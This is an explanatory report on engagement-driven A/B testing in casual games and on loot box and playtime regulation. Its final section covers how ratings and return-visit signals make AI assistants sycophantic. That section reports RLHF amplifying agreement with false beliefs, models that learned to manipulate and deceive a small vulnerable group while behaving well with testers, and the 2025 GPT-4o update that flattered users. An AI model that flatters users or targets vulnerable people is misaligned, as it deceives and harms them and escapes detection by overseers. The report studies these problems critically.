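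Tests in industry are usually short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts from three days to three months. Participants said a change to how social media content is ranked may take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds along a simple exponential curve, a seven-day test would detect only about 15% of it.

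The test also misses some harms however long it runs. Game logs don't record regret, for example. Distrust may build up over many changes, and both groups in a new test have already experienced the earlier ones. If both groups distrust the studio equally, comparing them won't reveal it. Sigerson and colleagues add that short experiments tend to over-represent very active users, who may react differently from people who play once a fortnight.

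Some metrics can hide a loss even while the test is running. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that activity per active user can rise in the short term while total engagement falls. For example, 1,000 players who average 10 rounds a day play 10,000 rounds in total. If a change drives away 150 of them and the rest average 11 rounds, the average per active player rises by 10% but the total falls to 9,350.

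One workshop participant described how a team can make a useful metric unreliable, an example of Goodhart's law in its causal form. In this hypothetical case, past experiments show that people who are active after seven days are usually active after 60, so the team sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day 7, but day-7 activity no longer predicts day-60 activity well.

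### Ten successful tests that lose players

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a game's new players return on day 7 and a tenth of those are still playing after a year, so one-year return is 2%. The studio makes ten changes, one after another. Each raises day-7 return by 2% of its current value, but also adds obligations that make those returning players 5% less likely to last the year.

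| | Original game | After one change | After ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who return on day 7 | 20.0% | 20.4% | 24.4% |
| Share of those still playing after a year | 10.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| All new players still playing after a year | 2.00% | 1.94% | 1.46% |

Every change passes its seven-day test, and together they raise day-7 return by more than a fifth. They also cut one-year return by 27%.

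Running each test for a year would probably not have prevented this. With 100,000 players in each version, the gain of 0.4 points on day 7 is about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant. The loss of 0.06 points after a year is about one standard error, which the studio would usually attribute to chance. It would need nearly 400,000 players in each version for a loss of that size to be significant.

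A long-running control group, or holdout, would make the loss much easier to detect. The studio would keep some randomly chosen players on the original game while everyone else received all ten changes. After a year the gap would be 0.54 points, or about three standard errors with only 10,000 players in each group.

The real effects might not multiply neatly. One daily task takes two minutes, but ten take 20, and players may put up with the first few tasks and quit only as more are added. In that case an early change might do no harm when tested alone, however long the test ran. The studio might also earn more overall despite the lower one-year return rate, because more people would be playing and buying in the early weeks.

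### What longer experiments have found

Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' study largely agreed that a change that looks good in a short test rarely looks bad in a long one. Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants also thought that published research overstates reversals because reversals make more interesting stories.

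But the ten changes in the example would not have produced such a reversal at Microsoft's standard either, since none of the individual losses would have been significant. Two months may also be too short for some effects. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The combined effect of many changes matters most here, and the workshop paper explicitly leaves out ways of measuring it.

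Sigerson and colleagues do list several cases where the long run differed from the short run:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was above the control group's after a year |
| Facebook used fewer checks on content quality for some users | Activity was higher on most measures after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
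| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was above the control group's after three months |
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users rose by 7% | The gain shrank to 2.5% |

In the first three cases, a company that decided after a month or less would have chosen the version that people eventually used less. The Facebook notification test is the closest to casual games, which also send notifications to bring people back. The Pinterest result is a counterexample, because the gain shrank but remained.

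Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches to finish the same task, but gradually came back less often. Counting searches could have made the extra effort look like engagement, much as counting rounds makes repeated failure at a level look like play.

The workshop's evidence is weaker for games. Participants named "hyper monetization" on gaming platforms as one of the cases where reversals are more common, because it raises revenue at first and later reduces it by driving players away, but the paper cites no published game data for this. These cases show that short tests can approve changes that do damage later, and practitioners say this happens in games. The claim that a series of individually successful changes has gradually reduced a casual game's audience is an inference from how the tests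 work.

Testing can also favour designs that put less pressure on players, as it did with the easier boards in Ascarza and colleagues' experiment. The design that wins a test depends on which changes the team proposes as well as on the metric.

### Do players leave games they dislike?

A studio can reply that if daily rewards or notifications made players miserable, return visits would fall and the studio would remove those features. Players can install another free game in a minute, and most players of a typical mobile game leave within a week. The workshop's finding that reversals are rare gives this reply some support, since it suggests that many short-term gains last.

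The reply works best for new players, who have little to lose by leaving. A player who has spent two years on a farm, holds 800 credits that are worthless elsewhere and has eight neighbours relying on them has other reasons to stay besides enjoyment. Some dark patterns raise return visits by giving players more to lose by leaving, so for these designs a high return rate is poor evidence that players are content.

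Players can also dislike part of a game and still prefer playing it to quitting. Suppose someone gets ten units of enjoyment a week from a puzzle game and loses three to daily chores. They will keep playing as long as nothing else offers more than seven, and the studio will see a loyal player. The threat of players leaving stops the studio from making the game worse than their best alternative, but not from making it worse than it could be. If most of the highest-earning games have similar appointments and currencies, as Chen, Wang and Xiao found, the best alternative may well have the same chores.

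## How laws and design limits have performed

Players often keep playing games despite designs they dislike, so the risk of losing players may not lead studios to remove those designs. Governments have set rules that range from requiring companies to publish loot box odds to banning the sale of loot boxes, and some studios and players have set their own limits. Researchers have mostly measured whether companies obey the rules, and have much less evidence on whether players spend less or enjoy their games more as a result.

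### Publishing the odds

Disclosure rules require companies to tell players the chance of getting each random prize. China passed one into law in 2017. South Korea's games industry introduced its own the same year, and its oversight body consistently reported compliance above 90%. But that body could do little more than publish the names of companies that broke the rule. It listed Valve's game Dota 2 for more than five years without result. South Korea made disclosure a legal requirement in March 2024.

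To see how well companies followed the new law, Xiao and Park (2025), in *Better than industry self-regulation*, took the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in South Korea on the day it came into force. They played each for up to an hour, until they found a loot box on sale. Ninety games had one, and 76 of those disclosed the odds. Studies with similar methods allow a comparison with other countries:

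| Country and year | Basis of the rule | Share of games with loot boxes that disclosed odds |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | Law | 95.6% |
| South Korea, 2024 | Law, actively enforced | 84.4% |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Industry self-regulation | 64.0% |
| Netherlands, 2024 | General consumer law, rarely enforced | 34.9% |

These figures suggest that specific laws work better than self-regulation, but they come from different countries in different years. The Dutch figure is low partly because nearly a quarter of the games there were social casino games, in which people bet virtual currency that they can't turn back into cash. Without those games, the rate was 48.4% in the Netherlands and 85.1% in South Korea.

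The law's effect within South Korea is harder to judge. The industry body's figure of over 90% is higher than the 84.4% that Xiao and Park found, but the two aren't comparable, and the industry body had a reason to report good results. Xiao and Park also collected their data in the law's first weeks, when some companies may still have been working to comply.

Many games that disclosed their odds made them hard to find. Only 31 of the 76 either showed the odds automatically or had a button that mentioned probabilities. The most common method was a small symbol, such as a question mark, with no hint of what it led to. Mafia42 told players to look on its official online forum, which required them to verify their identity for full access. EA Sports FC Mobile had a clearly labelled button, but its link was broken, so the researchers counted the game as non-compliant.

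The law also requires odds for each prize, but 22 of the 76 games gave them only for broader classes of prize. Cordes and colleagues found that people who saw only the combined odds for a class offered more than people who saw the full odds. A company can therefore publish accurate odds and still leave players overestimating their chances.

South Korea's Game Rating and Administration Committee regularly checks the 100 most popular games and follows up on player complaints. In the law's first 100 days, it examined 1,255 cases and asked for corrections in 266. Companies had made 185 of these corrections by the time the committee reported its results. The government issued formal orders in five of the remaining cases, all involving overseas companies, none of which had complied.

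The Korean law's penalties are weak. A company that hides its odds commits a crime only if it ignores a formal order, and the maximum fine is ₩20 million, about $14,500. The law also allows up to two years in prison, but the committee said it would be difficult to apply Korean law to companies abroad, so it planned to ask Apple and Google to remove those companies' games from the Korean app stores. Removal would give the companies a strong reason to comply, but it would also cut players off from things they had already paid for.

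Checking that a game displays its odds doesn't show that they are true. In January 2024, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission, acting under separate consumer law, fined the games company Nexon ₩11.6 billion (about $8.9 million) for knowingly publishing false odds in its game MapleStory. The investigators relied on internal company documents.

A single player could hardly have proved it. Suppose a game states a 1% chance of getting a character and the true chance is 0.5%. After 1,600 boxes, a player would expect about 16 copies at the stated rate but would typically have eight. That gap is two standard errors, roughly enough to rule out bad luck. At the Japanese puzzle game's price of $3.07 a box, the test would cost more than $4,900. Players can pool their results, but an inspector with access to the company's records can check the odds much faster.

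Even accurate, visible odds may not change spending much. Xiao and Park cite a survey of Chinese players who had seen the odds. Most reported no change in spending, while about 20% said they spent less as a result and about 10% said they spent more. The survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, but its results are consistent with the Japanese puzzle game, where high spenders kept buying boxes while the odds were displayed.

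### Can buyers recognize a loot box?

Someone who doesn't realize that a purchase is random has no reason to look for its odds. In *Can consumers accurately identify loot boxes and loot box receipts?*, Hall, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested 595 adults, mostly Americans. Participants read a definition of a loot box, then rated how sure they were that each of ten game screenshots and ten receipts involved one. Half of the screenshots and half of the receipts did.

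The researchers scored how well each person's ratings separated images with a loot box from images without one. A score of 0.72 means that, given one of each, the person would rate the one with the loot box higher about 72% of the time. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Group | Screenshots | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and guardians | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Other adults | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| People who play video games | 0.77 | 0.69 |
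| People who never play | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The paper concludes that people did only slightly better than chance. That understates how well they did with the screenshots, where most groups scored about halfway between chance and a perfect score, but it is closer to the truth for receipts. Receipts matter because a parent may first learn of a child's purchase from an emailed one. Hall and colleagues mention a teenager who reportedly spent $7,625.88 on in-game currency and used it to buy loot boxes. A receipt for currency wouldn't necessarily show what the child bought with it.

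Parents at home may do worse than these participants, who had just read a definition. But the gap between parents and other adults was small, and age, which the researchers didn't adjust for, could explain some of it. The figures for people who never play come from only 76 participants.

PEGI, the European age-rating system, requires games with loot boxes to carry the notice "Contains Paid Random Items". Hall and colleagues cite earlier research that found consumers understood the notice poorly. Some companies also omit such labels. Xiao and Park found 31 games with loot boxes whose pages on the South Korean Google Play store didn't mention them.

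### Bans in Belgium and Brazil

A ban doesn't depend on whether buyers understand what they are buying. In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes broke the country's existing gambling law. EA stopped selling the currency for FIFA packs in Belgium in January 2019. But in 2022, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes, according to research that Xiao and Park cite.

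Surveys found loot boxes in about 80% of top mobile games in other Western European countries, so Belgium's ban seems to have had almost no effect on how many top games sold them there. Belgians' total spending could still have fallen if a few games that earned a lot from loot boxes removed them. The regulator lacked the resources to enforce its decision. Xiao and Park warn that a rule companies ignore can do harm, because parents who believe it protects their children may become less careful.

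A child-protection law that Brazil passed in September 2025 bans loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. It took effect in March 2026. Unlike the Belgian ban, it requires someone to decide which games minors are likely to play. A count like the Belgian one, repeated over several years, would show whether companies are removing loot boxes or only raising their games' age ratings.

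### China's limits on playing time

China restricts how long minors can play online games. A rule from November 2019 allowed them 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday. In 2021, the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Game companies have to check players' identities, but a child can get around the limit by using an adult's account.

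Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) studied China's 2019 playtime rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They used records of more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible fall in heavy play. Accounts were about 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule took effect as before it.

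The records didn't include players' ages, so the researchers couldn't look at minors separately. If, to use invented numbers, minors accounted for 20% of heavy play and the rule halved that amount, a 30% rise in heavy play among adults over the same months would still raise the total by 14%. That would be a large rise among adults, so the study is evidence against a big effect, but the researchers could have missed a moderate fall among minors. The study also can't show how the much stricter 2021 rule performed.

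Playing less might not have made young people better off either. Vuorre and colleagues found almost no link between playing time and later well-being, although they didn't study minors in China.

### Cases against deceptive design

The United States has no playing-time limits. Hoppe (2026) notes in *How Does US Consumer Protection Law Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes* that no federal or state statute expressly classifies loot boxes as gambling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has instead brought cases against particular companies.

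In December 2022, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC said Fortnite's confusing buttons led people to buy things by accident. A single press could charge a player who was only trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. The agency also accused Epic of locking the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card companies. Epic agreed to stop charging players without their clear consent.

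In January 2025, the maker of Genshin Impact, a game that sells characters through random draws, agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it had misled players about the odds and real cost of rare prizes. The company also agreed not to sell loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent, to disclose odds and exchange rates, and to let people buy loot boxes directly with real money instead of through several virtual currencies.

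The Epic case dealt with purchases that players never meant to make, which are easier to call harmful than purchases they wanted at the time and later regretted. The Genshin Impact settlement goes further by changing how the company sells its main product. But each settlement binds only the company that signed it, and the refund totals don't measure whether players' spending habits changed afterwards.

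In March 2025, European consumer authorities published principles for virtual currencies in games. Under these principles, companies should show the price of each item in real money and shouldn't force players to buy more currency than they need. The principles interpret existing law and create no new duties. *Life inside a video game* (Lo and Mora, 2026), published by the European consumer group BEUC, argues that confusing currencies still make it hard for players to track their spending, and that new legislation must address this.

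### Where the law stands in late 2026

The European Commission proposed that legislation, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. It cannot become law until the European Parliament and member states agree on a text. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) cites reports that companies would then have 12 months before the rules applied. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

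The draft would treat adults and minors very differently:

| Feature | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Paid loot boxes | Allowed, with odds shown and an option to turn them off | Banned |
| Payments to win or progress | Allowed | Banned |
| Virtual currency | Price shown in real money | The same, and off unless a parent approves |

Petrov says the ban on paying to progress would cover paid ways past artificial difficulty walls. This could stop a match-three game from charging a 15-year-old to pass a gate, and perhaps from selling boosters on a level that few players can pass without them. Of the measures discussed here, this one would most directly affect how casual games make money.

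The price rule would ignore bulk discounts and make prices in currencies such as V-Bucks somewhat clearer. But a player who can buy only bundles of 1,000 would still have to buy two for an item that costs 1,200.

Adults would also be able to switch off features that encourage compulsive use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that this covers features designed for that purpose and those whose effect a company could reasonably have foreseen. A regulator therefore wouldn't have to prove intent, a requirement that has been a weak point in definitions of dark patterns. Petrov gives streaks and unrequested notifications as examples. A studio that found such features through A/B tests would have trouble claiming it hadn't foreseen their effect on how often people play.

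The draft's reach depends largely on which games count as aimed at minors. Two European trade bodies read it as covering everything rated below PEGI 18. Petrov sees a problem with that reading, because since June 2026 PEGI has rated games that sell paid random items 16 or higher. The rating that warns about loot boxes would therefore place many games under the ban. A publisher could avoid the ban by seeking an 18 rating, but it would still have to refuse sales to any player it knew to be under 18.

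The trade bodies call the proposal disproportionate and say it would be "game over for the European games industry", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). Steininger's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the outcry arose because the proposal would heavily regulate the core of the free-to-play business. Germany's trade body objects more narrowly that the draft applies the same bans to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds. BEUC has welcomed the proposal.

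In the United States, players and their families are also suing game companies. Law360's *Roblox Addiction Judge Wonders 'Where We Are As A Society'* describes a California suit that accuses Epic Games, Roblox and Microsoft of addicting children to video games. The judge was considering whether the families had to take their claims to private arbitration. If companies can require arbitration, these cases may never produce a public ruling on how they designed their games. Law360's *Roblox, Fortnite Not Actually Classroom-Safe, Student Says* reports on a separate suit in which a Florida teenager says that addiction to Roblox and Fortnite harmed his schoolwork.

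A dispute between two companies has produced much larger sums. A federal judge in New York ordered Papaya Gaming to give up $719 million, on top of a $420 million jury verdict, according to Law360's *Papaya Owes $719M, Atty Fees In Gaming False Ad Case*. Firy had accused Papaya of falsely presenting its mobile games as contests of skill without bots. Secret bots would give a company the same kind of control as a hidden difficulty setting, since it could choose the strength of each player's opponent. The case concerned Papaya's claims about its games, so it doesn't prevent a studio that makes no such claims from adjusting difficulty.

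### Limits that studios and players set

Match-three games already use life systems to strictly limit how long people can play without paying. At the 39% win rate in Ascarza and colleagues' data, a full set of five lives lasts about eight rounds on average, or roughly 16 minutes. After that, players get two new lives an hour, enough for only three or four rounds.

A lives system is a poor safeguard, however, because the studio sells extra lives and sets the difficulty, which determines how long lives last. At the 51% win rate on Ascarza and colleagues' easier boards, five lives would last about ten rounds instead of eight. Each refill also gives the player a reason to come back half an hour later, so a system that ends sessions can increase return visits.

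Some games, such as the word game Wordle, release one puzzle a day. People who don't pay have to wait until the next day for another, but the publisher, the New York Times, lets subscribers play past puzzles. Wordle also counts consecutive wins, which may make a missed day feel like a loss. There is little evidence on how well this kind of limit works. To test it, a studio could give half its players one puzzle a day and the other half as many as they liked, then ask both groups about enjoyment and regret. Comparing playing time alone wouldn't show whether players were better off, because the limit reduces playing time by design.

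Players can dismiss a play reminder with a tap. Reminders could help people who lose track of time, but probably do less for people who know the time and still can't stop. Larche's suggestion that players choose their own time limit has the same weakness if they can easily override it. A studio could test both by asking people how long they mean to play and randomly giving some of them a reminder when that time is up. The measures would be working if more players stopped when they had planned to, even if their total playing time barely changed.

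Lifetime spending caps looked promising in Amano and Simonov's simulation, but that was not a test on real players.

Players with gambling problems spent less after a studio removed loot boxes from the online game Heroes of the Storm, according to a before-and-after study cited by Hall and colleagues. The study had no comparison group, so other changes over the same period could explain the drop. It is still the most useful evidence from real players because, unlike counts of published odds, it measured spending among the people most likely to be at risk.

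### Why some limits worked better than others

Outside checks seem to matter more than how strict a rule is. Belgium had the toughest loot box policy in Western Europe, but its regulator couldn't enforce it, and its top games sold loot boxes about as often as those elsewhere. South Korea required much less but checked games continuously, and got most of the corrections it requested within 100 days. Players' complaints helped, because people who have played a game for hundreds of hours notice things an inspector will miss. Comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of checking, because their laws, markets and games also differ.

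A company's willingness to comply also depends on what the rule costs it. Publishing odds is cheap if most players go on buying as before. Giving up loot boxes would have removed 96% of player spending in the Japanese puzzle game. A company that cares only about money will break a rule whenever:

extra revenue from breaking the rule > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

A large studio could profit from breaking a rule with a maximum fine of $14,500 even if it were certain to be fined. Under the Digital Fairness Act, a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of €60 million. If it thought the chance of that fine was 5%, it would expect to profit from any violation worth more than €3 million. The rules that could protect high spenders most therefore need the closest enforcement, because breaking them is likely to be worth the most.

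Limits also work less well when the player has to do something to benefit from them. Published odds help only a player who recognizes the loot box, finds the right symbol, understands the numbers and then decides not to buy. If half the players who reached each step completed it, about 6% would complete all four. Removing the boxes or leaving virtual currency off until a parent approves it requires nothing from the player.

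The off switch for adults falls in between, because players only have to decide once, but the compulsive features stay on for everyone who never does. People who struggle to stop playing may be especially slow to use the switch, or they may want it most. If the Act passes in this form, studios will have records of who turned the features off and how their play and spending changed. Regulators could learn more by requiring some games to start with those features off for a random half of new adult players and comparing how many in each group change the setting.

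## How satisfaction and usage signals shape an assistant

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is meant to be helpful, but helpfulness, like enjoyment, is hard to measure. Companies therefore tune assistants to things they can record, such as which of two answers people choose, how often they click thumbs-up and whether they come back the next day. These signals contain information about helpfulness, but people also tend to like being agreed with, so tuning can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

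### From comparisons to a reward model

An assistant starts as a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. The company trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, other software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

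In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's choices. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. They can't judge every answer that training produces, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It usually relies on this formula:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

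Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If people choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, A's reward is about 0.41 higher than B's. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read.

The reward is a proxy for helpfulness. Someone may pick an answer because it is correct, clear or in line with what they already thought, and the recorded choice is the same in each case.

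### Where ratings and usage enter

OpenAI combines rewards for answers that are correct, safe, in line with the company's published rules, and liked by users. A thumbs-up is easier to use in training than a return visit, because it applies to one answer, while a return visit comes later and could be due to any of the answers the person received.

Return visits can affect which version of an assistant people get. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small share of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and usage patterns. If a company has five candidates and releases the one with the most returning users, it has selected for return visits, even if it didn't train any of the candidates on that signal.

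Conversation length can enter either way. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, used it to help score replies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on labels generated automatically from users' behaviour in the app. The chatbot then wrote several possible replies to each message, and the software rejected those with low scores, leaving the language model unchanged.

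The company ran A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users. Conversations became up to 70% longer on average, and retention rose by more than 30%. The underlying model, GPT-J, had six billion parameters and was weak by current standards, so the gains didn't require a very capable model.

A user may want a longer chat with a fictional character, but a longer conversation with an assistant may mean that the user had to ask the same thing three times. Bing's users similarly reworded their searches when Microsoft gave them worse results.

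### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on rewards makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. They assume an idealized form of training that raises the reward as far as possible while limiting how much the model departs from its original behaviour. A number β sets the balance, and a higher β means stronger optimization. For a question in which the user states a false belief, their result amounts to:

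odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the answers that agree with the user, and *m*₀ is the same average over the answers that correct the user. Agreement increases exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀.

One of their test questions comes from a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat and thinks the answer is yes, which is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model agrees 20% of the time, and that all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another. The table shows how often the model agrees after training, depending on what people prefer:

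| β | People choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time | People choose the agreeing answer 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 in the middle column and divides them by 1.5 in the last. Strong optimization can therefore turn a mild preference, whether for agreement or for correction, into something the model does nearly every time. If the original model never agreed with the false belief, the odds of agreeing would start at zero and stay there.

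Weak optimization increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher *average* reward than corrections. Under strong optimization, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the result. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, which are especially flattering, have a reward of 3. Agreement then falls from 20% to 15% at β = 1 but rises to 42% at β = 2. A company that saw agreement fall after a little of this training could wrongly conclude that more would be safe.

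### Testing the argument on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often agreeing with the user earns a higher reward than correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

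They then had a different model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the rewards favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The researchers also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards.

The selection test is less demanding than it may seem, because the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the answers. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain, because the reward models may have favoured an encouraging tone rather than agreement. The researchers got the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, which may have made those answers more encouraging. On most questions the reward models favoured correction, so this experiment doesn't show that human feedback generally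 teaches models to agree with mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since someone who holds a false belief will probably prefer an answer that confirms it. They haven't tested this, but users who click a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions. A paid rater who doesn't share the belief has less reason to reward an answer that confirms it.

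They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the advantage and keep agreement at 20%. But the company would need software that reliably detects such agreement, and training could exploit that software's mistakes.

### How much do people prefer agreement?

Researchers at Meta looked for the bias in the human choices themselves. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. They applied it to three collections of human choices:

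| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

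A weak preference can still matter after strong optimization. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the muscle example. The comparison is rough because the 59% figures cover many true claims.

Chatbot Arena also fits the reassuring interpretation less well than the other two collections. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the preferred answer was 23.4 percentage points more likely to be the more agreeable one, compared with 14.2 points for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, the gap for the same kind of invalid claim was −2.3 points, so raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to an assistant's own feedback buttons, because its voters are ordinary users of a public site. But the collections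 differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't show that the type of rater caused the difference.

Companies can also replace human raters with an AI model that judges answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that sound desirable but might lead such a judge to reward agreement. Another AI model wrote the criteria, and those for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

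The researchers trained a small model with criteria that emphasized each value and, separately, with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasized the values and 36.9% when they favoured the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps. But the researchers had picked these values to produce an effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

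### Agreement with a known user

Many assistants now store facts about a user or summaries of past conversations and give them to the model along with each new question. This makes answers more personal but can also make them more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with questions written for fictional users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference.

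Agreement rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The average rise was only 2.4 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and maths separated the profile from the question. The users and questions were artificial, so the results show how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often this happens to real people.

This was the largest effect the study measured from changing an assistant's setup, and it required no new training. It doesn't show that personalization matters more than feedback, because the researchers never trained a model on the human choices they examined. In their training experiment, they trained one small model for a short time.

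### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Training on user feedback could also teach a model to treat a few people very differently from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings to manipulative or deceptive answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such answers, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

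Suppose manipulation raises the ratings of the vulnerable 2% of users by one point and lowers everyone else's by one point. A model that manipulates everybody lowers its average rating by 0.96 points, while one that manipulates only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.02. Training for a higher average rating therefore rewards the model for telling the two groups apart.

Such behaviour is hard to catch. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two vulnerable users on average, and none 13% of the time. Testers who react like most users would see only the good behaviour. The researchers tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

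The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, not that a company's assistant has learned it. Later work makes parts of the process more plausible. The profile experiments show that current models already respond differently depending on who the user is, and many assistants now have far more information about their users than a single conversation provides. In 2025, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings also led a widely used assistant to flatter people, although the flattery was open and aimed at users in general.

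### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got by default. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

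In its brief initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Three days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them separately had not revealed the problem, as can happen when a game studio approves one small change after another.

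OpenAI's standard tests before the release generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the investigation, OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful before the A/B test. In the test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI released it.

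The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it in the formal review. In either case, people who talked to the model noticed something that did not show up in the ratings or return visits.

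The case is strong evidence that makers can regret releasing a version even if it does better on user ratings and return visits. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of the same update with and without that reward. The case also does not show that most users disliked the flattery. The complaints came from the most vocal users, while users in the A/B test had liked the model.

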